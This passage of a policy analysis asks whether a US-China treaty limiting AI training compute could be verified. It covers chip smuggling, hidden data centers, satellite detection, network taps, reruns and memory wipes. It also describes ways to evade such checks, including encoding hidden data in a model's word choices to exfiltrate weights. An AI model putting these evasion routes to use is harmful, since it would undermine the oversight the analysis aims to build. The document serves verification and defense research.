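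Countries with more capable bureaucracies, however, broke the rule more often, apparently because running such restrictions takes skill. China has a capable bureaucracy and courts that can't overrule the party. If Simmons's results carry over to AI, they support the hawks' view, though because of China's courts rather than its lack of elections.

Simmons also found that countries that had accepted the rule were about 18 points less likely to impose restrictions than similar countries that hadn't. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reexamined the same rule and found that whatever led countries to accept it also made them more likely to comply, so part of the difference came from which countries accepted it.

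In some fields elections make compliance worse. Democracies violate investment treaties just as often as other states, according to *The Role of Democratic Governance and Indirect Expropriation*, because elected governments side with their voters against foreign investors. Rickard (2010), in *Democratic differences*, found that democracies with different electoral systems also differ widely in how well they follow trade rules. In human rights, Powell and Staton, in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation*, write that democracies and autocracies both break their agreements routinely. But ratifying a human rights treaty tends to do more good in more democratic countries and can be expected to do none in very autocratic ones with a weak civil society, as Neumayer (2005) found in *Do International Human Rights Treaties Improve Respect for Human Rights?*

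These studies mostly measure things outsiders can see, such as payment restrictions and abandoned allies, so they miss violations that stay secret. This omission matters for AI. If autocracies are better at hiding violations, the studies understate the difference in compliance between autocracies and democracies.

No study has settled whether democracies comply with international agreements more than autocracies do. Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev say in *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation* that nobody has investigated the question systematically. They plan an experiment in which 2,000 senior officials from ten countries will judge hypothetical treaties, and they expect officials in democracies and autocracies to differ less over technical agreements than over political ones. A ceiling on compute is technical in form, but the US and Chinese governments would both treat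 it as a question of national power.

### When Washington leaves

Chinese negotiators could also complain of asymmetry, because American governments change every four or eight years and new presidents have repeatedly left arms agreements that their predecessors signed.

| Agreement | United States left | Stated reason | Was the other party complying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | June 2002 | It prevented defenses against missiles from terrorists and "rogue states" | Washington did not base its exit on a violation |
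| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | May 2018 | Key limits would expire, and it left out missiles and Iran's conduct abroad | International inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear limits |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | August 2019 | Russia had built a forbidden missile | No, according to Washington and its NATO allies; Russia denied it |

The Iran deal was the easiest to leave, because President Obama never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty. The Senate had approved the other two, but the presidents who left them didn't ask it to vote again. Rules on AI have been just as easy to undo. In October 2023 Biden ordered American developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

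Leaving an agreement openly does less harm than cheating, since the other party knows it is free to respond, but it can still hurt the party that is behind. An open collapse would favor the United States, because American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones and could restart on a larger scale. China would benefit more from secret cheating because it can keep secrets better. The two governments therefore have different reasons to distrust the same agreement.

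The INF Treaty gives hawks a better example than the other two. In 2014 Washington publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty, but it stayed in for five more years, keeping to limits it said Russia was violating. Only sixteen days after withdrawing, it tested a missile that the treaty had banned.

### Who could stop their own companies today

Neither country has a public rule capping the compute a developer may use to train a model. American states have gone furthest on disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish how they manage risks, including risks from models they use only internally. SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. But IFP points out that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a separate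 bill would strengthen whistleblower protection nationwide. Both were still proposals when IFP described them.

The federal government has acted faster by using powers that Congress gave it for other purposes. Its June letter to Anthropic, which took two models off the market, relied on export controls. Dodge and Hochberg call the letter's wording very vague and say it left unclear whether the controls covered the models or only their use. Withdrawing a model from customers also doesn't stop a company from training a better one. Courts could slow the government down too. A company ordered to halt a training run could ask a judge to block the order, and the Center for American Progress reports that plaintiffs have already sued to make the administration publish its secret testing framework.

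Washington could probably enforce a limit on its own companies if Congress passed one. IFP thinks domestic enforcement may be feasible today without new technology, because the government can threaten legal action. It names seven leading American developers, few enough to watch closely. Concordia AI counts ten in China, so the common objection that the United States has more private laboratories to police is weak. The bigger difference is that American companies can fight an order in court and in Congress.

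China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for many services offered to the public. They don't apply to a model that its developer keeps to itself, so a Chinese company could train something dangerous without breaking them. But the Communist Party doesn't need a specific rule to stop a company. In November 2020, regulators halted a huge share sale by Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was to begin.

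Beijing's orders are less effective against people who can hide. In 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, which, like AI training, takes many chips and a lot of electricity. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance recorded China's share of the world's mining falling to zero that July and returning to about 22 percent in September, apparently because many miners had gone underground. The figures rely on internet addresses, which miners can disguise. Frontier training needs thousands of chips working closely together, so a ban on it should be easier to enforce than one on scattered miners.

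Beijing could therefore probably stop its ten leading developers faster than Washington could stop its seven. But foreigners would struggle to tell whether all ten had stopped or whether Beijing had secretly told one to continue.

### Terms that would narrow the gap

Negotiators can write an agreement that relies less on a free press, which China lacks. The most direct way is to give each country the same right to inspect the other. A closed government can accept this, as the Soviet Union did when it let American inspectors into its missile bases under the INF Treaty. Those inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided, and by the American account Russia began developing a missile the treaty banned a few years later. That timing is what we would expect if inspections had been holding Russia back, though it doesn't prove that they were.

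Washington would learn more than Beijing from equal inspection rights, because American journalists and employees already reveal a lot about American companies. Beijing would give up more secrecy under the same clause, and might want something in return.

The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) points out that researchers anywhere can examine models with public weights, which include most Chinese models, without trusting the developer. But a company that had broken a limit could avoid this scrutiny by not publishing its model.

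Washington and Beijing could also proceed in short, reciprocal steps, pausing for two months at a time and renewing the pause only after checks. Where no outside authority can enforce an agreement, as Simmons (2010) explains in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, each party complies only while it gains more from continuing than from breaking it. If the checks caught a violator with probability d in each period, the violation would last 2/d months on average. That is four months, or half of an eight-month lead, if d is 50 percent, and eight months, the whole lead, if d is 25 percent. Short steps are therefore useful only when the checks are fairly good.

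Congress could also tie American compliance to China's. In 2015 it required the president to state every 90 days whether he could certify that Iran was keeping the nuclear deal. A similar law on AI could suspend the limits on American companies if the president couldn't certify Chinese compliance, so that American courts would stop enforcing a rule China had abandoned. But Trump refused to certify the Iran deal in October 2017, although inspectors had found Iran within its limits, and Beijing would expect the same from a president who disliked an AI agreement.

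Exit clauses raise the same problem. The Anti-Ballistic Missile and INF treaties both required six months' notice of withdrawal. If China was cheating, the United States could lose three quarters of an eight-month lead while it waited out that notice. But if either country could leave overnight for any reason, Beijing would have little reason to trust an American promise. Negotiators could allow immediate suspension when a country refused an inspection and require long notice otherwise.

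R Street warns that a country that leaves a treaty can hurt those that stay, even if it leaves openly. After Japan left the naval limits of the 1920s, the other powers had fleets built to fit a treaty Japan no longer recognized. New battleships took years to build, whereas AI companies that kept their staff and chips during a pause could resume development much sooner.

It would be a mistake for American negotiators to ask China for looser obligations as well as an easy exit. American lawyers might still read a vague limit strictly while Beijing read it as it pleased, so it would be safer to make the limit exact and put the flexibility in the exit clause. Negotiators may be tempted to ask for looser obligations anyway. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, in *Careful Commitments*, argue that democratic leaders foresee the consequences of breaking a promise and so may prefer flexible or limited ones.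 Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017) likewise expect democracies to avoid the most strictly binding environmental agreements.

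## Whether China could hide the computing power

Inspection rights are useful only if inspectors know which buildings to visit. China could declare most of its data centers, pass every check there and train a forbidden model at an undeclared site. McGuire doesn't explain why he thinks an agreement would be "impossible to verify", but hidden compute is probably the best reason he could give.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide policing an agreement into three tasks: watching the chips at known sites, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as limits get stricter, because smaller violations leave fewer traces.

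### How many chips China has

Researchers usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, converting each chip's peak speed into a number of Nvidia H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives these estimates, mostly for chips that Chinese companies had acquired or could rent by the end of 2025:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
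| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented capacity abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the world's AI computing power. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated it from what China's AI models need and got nearly the same number, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the total is right to within a factor of ten. Peak speeds may also overstate what Chinese chips can do, since no outsider has properly tested how well Huawei's perform in large clusters.

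A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. (One petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations a second.) If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals the output of about 1.6 million H100 chips, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million in China. The Chinese government evidently keeps some count of its own, though it may not include smuggled chips.

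Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000, and two cases make up about nine tenths of those. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centers appeared to hold about 50,000 fewer chips than it had imported. Most of the allegations remain unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

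To estimate the rest, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling is discovered. It used a range of 10 to 80 percent, with a middle value of about 25 percent, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found more diverted chips in six months of government records and thinks its count is almost certainly too low.

Chinese factories are unlikely to add much computing power soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

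Export controls can push Chinese companies from legal purchases, which leave records that inspectors could use later, to smugglers, who try to leave none. When Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, Chinese companies had more reason to buy on the black market. McGuire's maximum pressure would therefore make a later agreement harder to check, unless it also stopped the smuggling, as he intends.

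### Computing power that China rents

Rented capacity is the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's table. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would answer.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, should produce better information. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), its purpose is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around restrictions on American chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the main terms:

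- Suppliers need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries.
- Compute becomes significant above 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure that combines speed and numerical precision. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.
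- Data centers that share work over a network count as one.
- Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.
- Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand also need a license, with an exception for companies that have American headquarters.

Washington could learn from license applications who rents computing power and how much, which ChinaTalk couldn't find out. But the rule depends on what suppliers know about their customers, and in the Supermicro case the alleged buyer was a front company.

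Rented computing power may be the easiest part of China's supply to police under an agreement on limits, because it sits in countries where Washington can threaten to cut off the operators' chips. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use it for large training runs, since the data would have to travel too far. A reader in the discussion quoted above, possibly the same one, blamed China's rules on sending data abroad rather than distance.

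### What a forbidden training run would need

How much computing power China would have to hide depends on the limit an agreement sets. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and averages 40 percent of that speed. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 34,000 American homes.

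| Training run | Chips | Power | Share of the 1.8 million chips in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | 0.02% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | 0.2% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW | 1.6% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 400 MW | 16% |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that span this whole range. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, while two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP. Breaking the higher limit would take about a sixth of all the chips in China and the output of a fair-sized power station, while breaking MIRI's would take a few hundred chips and as much power as 340 homes use.

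Counting chips would not show whether China had hidden enough computing power for a run at any of these levels. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 4,500 simultaneous runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, 45 of 10²⁶ or four of 10²⁷. Verification would still require looking for the site, and a 400-megawatt site for a 10²⁷ run is much easier to find than a 0.4-megawatt site for a 10²⁴ run.

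A high ceiling is easier to police but permits more dangerous models. A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow models with nearly 50 times GPT-4's training compute. MIRI's ceiling would rule such models out, but violations would be much harder to detect. (Better algorithms would also reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs, which would push any ceiling down over time.)

### How analysts find a large site

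Analysts can start with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Locating the chips is harder. Epoch AI has found sites that hold about 15 percent of them, though it looked only for the largest sites.

Data centers also need specialized power, cooling and networking equipment. Baker and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that this equipment could be checked through its suppliers' public and private documents. A company that bought cooling for 40 megawatts but declared a 10-megawatt site would need to explain the difference.

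Satellites can photograph large sites without China's permission. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so a site using 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Joshua Clymer, whose work Koopmanschap and Barten cite, built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. In its test sample, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four misses are too few to establish an exact threshold, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. But a 40-megawatt site is well above 10 megawatts, and a 0.4-megawatt site is well below.

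A search for smaller data centers would also cover more innocent ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If analysts wrongly suspected 1 percent of them, they would have about 3 to 13 false leads at the 10-megawatt threshold and 100 to 300 at the 0.1-megawatt threshold. Each lead in China might require an inspection that Beijing would resent.

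Electricity records would help reveal hidden data centers because, unlike most offices, data centers use a lot of power day and night. But an agreement would have to require Chinese utilities to hand over the records and include China's consent to surveillance flights.

Large projects also need engineers, builders and suppliers, who may talk, and intelligence agencies may intercept their messages. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that human sources will become more important as AI floods other kinds of intelligence with noise and disinformation. China's secrecy laws make such sources hard to recruit. It is also unclear how hard Washington has looked. CNAS (2025) was still recommending that the government make export control enforcement a top intelligence priority and that Congress authorize a whistleblower program.

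All these methods work less well against a government that is trying to hide its computing power. In that case, Koopmanschap and Barten write, nobody can rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The 29,000 chips in the example fall within that range.

### How likely detection is, and how soon

Few researchers have tried to quantify how well China could hide computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with an agreement, including a group aimed at covert projects, but ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits.

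The most relevant estimate comes from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In a passage that a reader quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*, the group's researchers estimated with 80 percent confidence that China could hide 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute before Washington had "unambiguous evidence of violation". The estimate assumes that China started diverting chips a year before an agreement and that both governments acted competently.

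Applied to today's 20 million H100-equivalents, that range is 20,000 to 280,000. The lower figure would be slightly too small for the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the example, and the upper figure would be slightly too small for a 10²⁷ FLOP run. The range also depends on a standard of "unambiguous evidence". Washington might strongly suspect a much smaller project, and would then have to decide whether to act on that suspicion.

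The group worries about this less than a hawk would, because it thinks a hidden project would progress slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports that inspectors could trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips. A project that used the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, even slow detection would be enough.

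But the estimate applies to a plan in which the two countries keep adding monitored chips while restricting research into better algorithms, so the hidden share shrinks every year. Under an agreement like MIRI's, which stops large training runs altogether, a secret project would face no advancing rival, and the same hidden chips would matter more. The group also says its members disagreed about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

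Nuclear inspections offer only a limited benchmark for finding hidden computing power. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses a goal of about a 90 percent chance of detecting significant diversions of nuclear material. That goal mainly concerns material that inspectors have already measured, so it is a poor guide to their chance of finding a secret plant.

A smuggling case gives some evidence of how quickly the US detects hidden computing power. According to the indictment, Supermicro servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. The Justice Department announced the case in March 2026, judging from a speech by Representative Moolenaar in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026). That delay of at least ten months is longer than the eight-month lead McGuire assumes. Officials knew before the public, since the Commerce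 Department had already put a hold on some shipments, but it isn't clear how long before.

An example with invented numbers shows why several detection methods are better than one. Suppose that in a year satellites have a 50 percent chance of finding a hidden site, supplier records 40 percent and human sources 30 percent. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three methods miss the site is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21 percent, so the chance that at least one finds it is 79 percent. At the same rate, the chance of finding it within eight months is about 65 percent.

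In the earlier example of two governments deciding whether to race, a 65 percent chance of detection would deter a government that put the risk of losing control at 20 percent. A government that put the risk at 10 percent would still cheat unless the chance of detection was at least 74 percent. The three detection methods probably aren't independent, because a government careful enough to fool satellites would also keep a close watch on suppliers and staff.

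### Training spread over several sites

Developers usually train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange updates constantly. Newer methods let separate groups of chips work on their own copies of the model and exchange updates less often. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark, described tests in which such methods did about as well as ordinary training on models with up to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Developers have since trained a 72-billion-parameter model in a similar way. The largest models have a trillion or more parameters, and it is unclear how much efficiency the methods would lose at that size.

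If training can be split across data centers well enough, China could carry out a large run in secret without a large site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that data centers with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a run that none could manage alone. Inspectors might then have to monitor fairly small data centers as well. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings. The new US rule on rented computing also accounts for this problem by counting linked data centers together.

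Spreading the work has drawbacks for the violator, because more sites mean more staff, more suppliers and more traffic between them. If each of six sites independently had a 20 percent chance of discovery, the chance of discovering at least one would be 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 percent. Finding one would give Washington a reason to demand inspections, even if it did not expose the others.

### Chips that nobody counted

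New chips would be easier to track than existing ones. Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could monitor these suppliers and, if Beijing let them in, the factories that make Chinese chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went to a monitored site, the search for hidden chips would have to succeed only once, at the start.

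That first search would be hard, both because Beijing might lie and because it may not know where all the smuggled American chips went. Reselling them is legal in China, and reporters have found dozens of vendors there, some of whom sold a few hundred chips at a time. An honest Chinese declaration could therefore be wrong by tens of thousands of chips, and an American inspector who found an undeclared cluster might mistake a gap in the records for cheating.

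Negotiators could allow a grace period for owners to declare smuggled chips and keep them. Hawks would dislike this, since it would pardon the smuggling they have spent years trying to stop. But anyone who still had undeclared chips after the deadline would have a much weaker excuse.

The uncounted chips would also age. Some would break, and Nvidia would not repair smuggled ones. The 2025 edition of Scher and Thiergart's report estimates that computing per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, after three years a violator with the newest chips could do the 10²⁶ FLOP run at a site using about 10 megawatts, which is close to the smallest that satellites reliably find. A violator who could get only the old chips would still need 40 megawatts. Tracking new chips would therefore help keep hidden sites large enough for satellites to find.

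### What intelligence has missed before

Hawks can reply that secret weapons programs have escaped notice even where inspectors and satellites were looking. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a large secret program to enrich uranium while international inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites and reported nothing wrong. In November 2010, North Korean officials showed Siegfried Hecker, a visiting American scientist, a hall that they said held 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex that American satellites had watched for decades.

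Intelligence agencies have had successes too. The United States, Britain and France exposed Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow in 2009, before it began operating, and Israel destroyed a secret Syrian reactor in 2007, before it was finished. But by then both had been under construction for years. An agency that did equally well against a secret AI project might still be too late to protect an eight-month lead.

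The comparison is closer for small AI projects than for large ones. A centrifuge plant uses fairly little electricity and can look like any other industrial building, much like the 0.4-megawatt site in the example. A 40-megawatt data center is easier to spot. But nuclear work, unlike computing, can leave radioactive particles that inspectors collect on a cloth.

Intelligence agencies also sometimes suspect violations that aren't happening. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq no longer had. A false accusation about a data center could end an AI agreement that China was keeping, so Washington would need a way to check its suspicions before acting on them. Baker and colleagues think satellite images would be most useful combined with inspections of suspect sites, like those that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand.

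## What inspectors could check

Inspectors at a site that China had declared would know where the chips were, but hawks doubt they could find out what the chips were doing. Dodge and Hochberg write that "proprietary technological models make effective verification impossible," presumably because no company would open its models to a rival's inspectors.

Whether they are right depends on what a country has to prove. An agreement on limits might depend on any of these statements:

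- The site holds a certain number of chips, and nobody has added or removed any.
- The chips are only doing inference, which means running finished models, and are not training new ones.
- The model they run is the one that passed its safety tests.
- A permitted training run uses the agreed code and data.

Counting chips is ordinary inspection work. The other statements concern software, which an operator can change in seconds.

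### Counting chips and switching them off

Inspectors could start counting chips almost at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, describes visits in which inspectors would check the chips in a building against a register and install cameras to make sure that none left. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors.

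Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show the farthest it could be from each server. Light covers 300 kilometers in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers within two thousandths of a second can't be more than 300 kilometers away. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer in its place.

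Inspectors can also confirm that a data center is off. The MIRI draft would require chips to be shut down wherever other methods couldn't show what they were doing, and inspectors or approved devices would keep checking that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider shutdown a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from one place.

Inspectors could verify at least one limit at a declared site, which is a shutdown. A meter and a few cameras can show that a building has no electricity and so isn't training a model. But shutting down is expensive because the same chips serve paying customers, and neither government is likely to accept it except for a small part of its computing capacity.

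### Telling training from inference

If the chips stay on, inspectors need to know whether they are training AI models. Researchers have told different kinds of AI work apart using measurements such as power use. But the 2025 edition of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that nobody in those experiments was trying to fool the researchers. An operator could run useless calculations to change those measurements.

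Scher and Thiergart think limiting the data traffic between groups of chips is more promising. In their example, 128 chips exchange data freely but have only a narrow connection to everything else. Users' questions and the model's answers are small enough to pass through it. Training across many groups is much harder, because the groups have to exchange updates that can be as large as the model.

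Suppose the connection carries 10 megabytes a second and each update has one byte for each of a model's trillion parameters. Sending one update would take about 28 hours, whereas ordinary training exchanges updates many times an hour. A cheater could also use the methods for training across distant sites here, and if they compressed each update a hundredfold, sending it would take about 17 minutes. The limit would therefore slow training greatly but not prevent it.

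Inspectors could make such cheating harder by having the operator periodically wipe the chips' memory, which would destroy a half-trained model. To prove that the wipe is complete, the operator fills the memory with data that the inspectors can predict but that takes a while to compute. The inspectors then ask for randomly chosen pieces and allow very little time for an answer. A machine that had kept something else in memory would be missing some pieces and could not recompute them in time.

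The difference between training and inference is also becoming less clear. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems, which is inference, and rewarding the attempts that succeed. A declared site could generate the attempts while a smaller, undeclared site used the results to update the model, so inspectors would have to check what the chips were producing as well as how they were connected.

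### Checking a sample of the work

The most ambitious method is to record everything that goes in and out of a group of chips and then repeat some of the work. It relies on hashes, which are short strings computed from data. Changing one character of the data gives a different hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the data. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, proposes these steps:

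1. A device called a network tap copies the data that passes through the cables.
2. The tap computes hashes of the data and sends only those to the inspecting government. The operator keeps the data.
3. The inspecting government later picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. The operator feeds that data into a small, isolated set of computers inside its own data center. If the data doesn't match the hashes, the operator has failed the check.
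5. Those computers repeat the work with the model the operator says it used, and compare the results.
6. The inspecting government learns little more than whether the sample passed.

Neither government has to trust the other's computers. Each supplies its own set for the isolated room, a third party supplies another, and no result leaves the room until all three sets produce the same one. The taps can be installed in existing data centers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting them on every cable that carries information into or out of the cluster.

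Inspectors could learn a lot from a small random sample of a site's tasks. If one task in 1,000 breaks the rules, a sample of 5,000, out of the millions a large site handles each day, has a 99.3 percent chance of including at least one violation (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). The inspecting government can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheater risks being caught later by methods that don't exist yet.

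Rerunning the work doesn't always give exactly the same result, because AI chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the answer slightly. *DiFR* (2025) therefore compares the outputs with a statistical test. The checker measures how far the original output is from the repeated one, then decides whether ordinary numerical noise could explain the difference or whether the operator must have used another model or different settings.

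*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) used this kind of test to look for data hidden in a model's answers. A model often picks at random among several suitable words, and a cheater could encode data in those choices. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the test left room for hidden data in less than 0.5 percent of the output. Smuggling out a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one day. This is a strong result, but the largest models have at least 30 times as many parameters.

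The test wrongly flagged honest output 0.01 percent of the time. If that rate applied to each of 5,000 daily checks, an honest site would produce a false alarm about every two days. Cankaya worries that a government that treated every mismatch as cheating would soon wreck the agreement, and that a cheater who was caught could blame a malfunction. The two governments would need to agree beforehand on how to respond to an alarm, but Cankaya does not specify a procedure.

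Reruns check only the work an operator has declared. To find out whether the chips did other work, inspectors would add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done, using power meters as a guide. If all of China's roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents were at declared sites and inspectors could be wrong by 10 percent, the uncertainty would cover 180,000 of them, enough for six runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. A cheater would still have to combine spare chip time from many buildings without the taps detecting it.

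Training is harder to check than inference. The operator could save the model at regular intervals, and inspectors could rerun the training from one saved version with the declared code and data to see whether they reached the next. But taps would have to cover either the whole training cluster or the much busier cables inside it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the RAND paper by Baker and colleagues, also lists as unsolved the problem of detecting code and data designed to pass a partial rerun.

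### Security features inside chips

Some recent chips have a feature called confidential computing, which runs the chip's work in an encrypted area and produces a signed statement of which software and model the chip has loaded. Lawfare says that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support this, and that an approach piloted by OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic "could be applied at scale today".

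That may be true between a company and a friendly regulator, but rival governments have a harder problem, because they can trust the signature only if they trust the chip's maker. Beijing would have to trust that Nvidia had not given Washington a way to forge statements, and Washington would need the same assurance about Huawei and Beijing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers, adds that the feature usually can't yet handle the largest models and gives limited protection against someone with physical access to the chip. In a declared Chinese data center, the people with that access would work for the party being inspected.

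Inspecting the chips would not reliably reveal tampering. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya's design therefore has the three sets of computers in the isolated room check one another, instead of relying on one set that everybody trusts.

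Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually avoid the problem. They let an operator prove mathematically that a certain model produced a certain answer, without revealing the model. Until recently, generating such a proof took many orders of magnitude longer than generating the answer. According to the workshop's account, that difference has been shrinking over the past two years, and real-time proofs for frontier models are plausible in the coming years.

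### What engineers have tested

Two small companies are building the main pilots. Amodo Design, a hardware firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is combining network taps with *DiFR*'s statistical test on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The company has not published results for the whole system.

Amodo Design's published results for memory wiping are mixed. *Memory Wipes* describes a trial on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, that wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. From further tests on larger machines, the engineers estimated that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks but could take more than 24 hours with them. One disk advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160. The engineers also corrected their first results, which had left out part of the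 security requirement. A site that stopped for a day at every wipe would lose a lot of business, so the disks would probably have to sit outside the monitored groups of chips.

The startup Lucid Computing is preparing a tougher trial. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month plan to fit two servers with equipment that checks where their 16 H100 chips are, how the operator uses them and which model is loaded. A government-funded institute will then attack the system, and Lucid won't see the test plan in advance. The results are to be published even if the attack succeeds, but there are none yet. Lucid says the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

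Lucid also reports Amodo's assessment of the whole field. The mathematics of reruns has advanced well, but work on securing the rerun computers, installing taps and physical security is "not on track", and nobody has begun attacking a complete rerun system to test whether it is secure. This gap is serious because China's engineers would have every reason to look for weaknesses if Beijing meant to cheat. Both pilots also use Nvidia chips, while Chinese chips supply about half of the AI computing power inside China.

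Broader reviews reach similar conclusions. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they examined still needed years of research, but physical access could often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues expect that methods based on chips, taps and sensors will remain possible to evade until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews need much less preparation, though their value depends on whether people in China are willing to talk.

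McGuire is therefore close to right about a rule that lets data centers keep running but forbids certain uses of them. Nobody today could verify such a rule with confidence against a government determined to evade it. That is because the engineering is unfinished, and none of these reviews finds that verification is impossible in principle.

### What inspection would give away

Methods differ in how much they tell the other government.

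| Method | What it could prove | What the other side learns | Works on existing chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Number of chips; that a site is off | Layout, equipment and size of the site | Yes |
| Location signals | Roughly where a chip is | General location | Needs new chips or an added processor |
| Power readings | Rough type of work | When the chips work and how hard | Yes |
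| Traffic limits | That large-scale training would be very slow | How the chips are connected | Yes, with changes to the network |
| Taps and reruns | Which model did the sampled work | Hashes and results, if the isolated room is secure | Yes |
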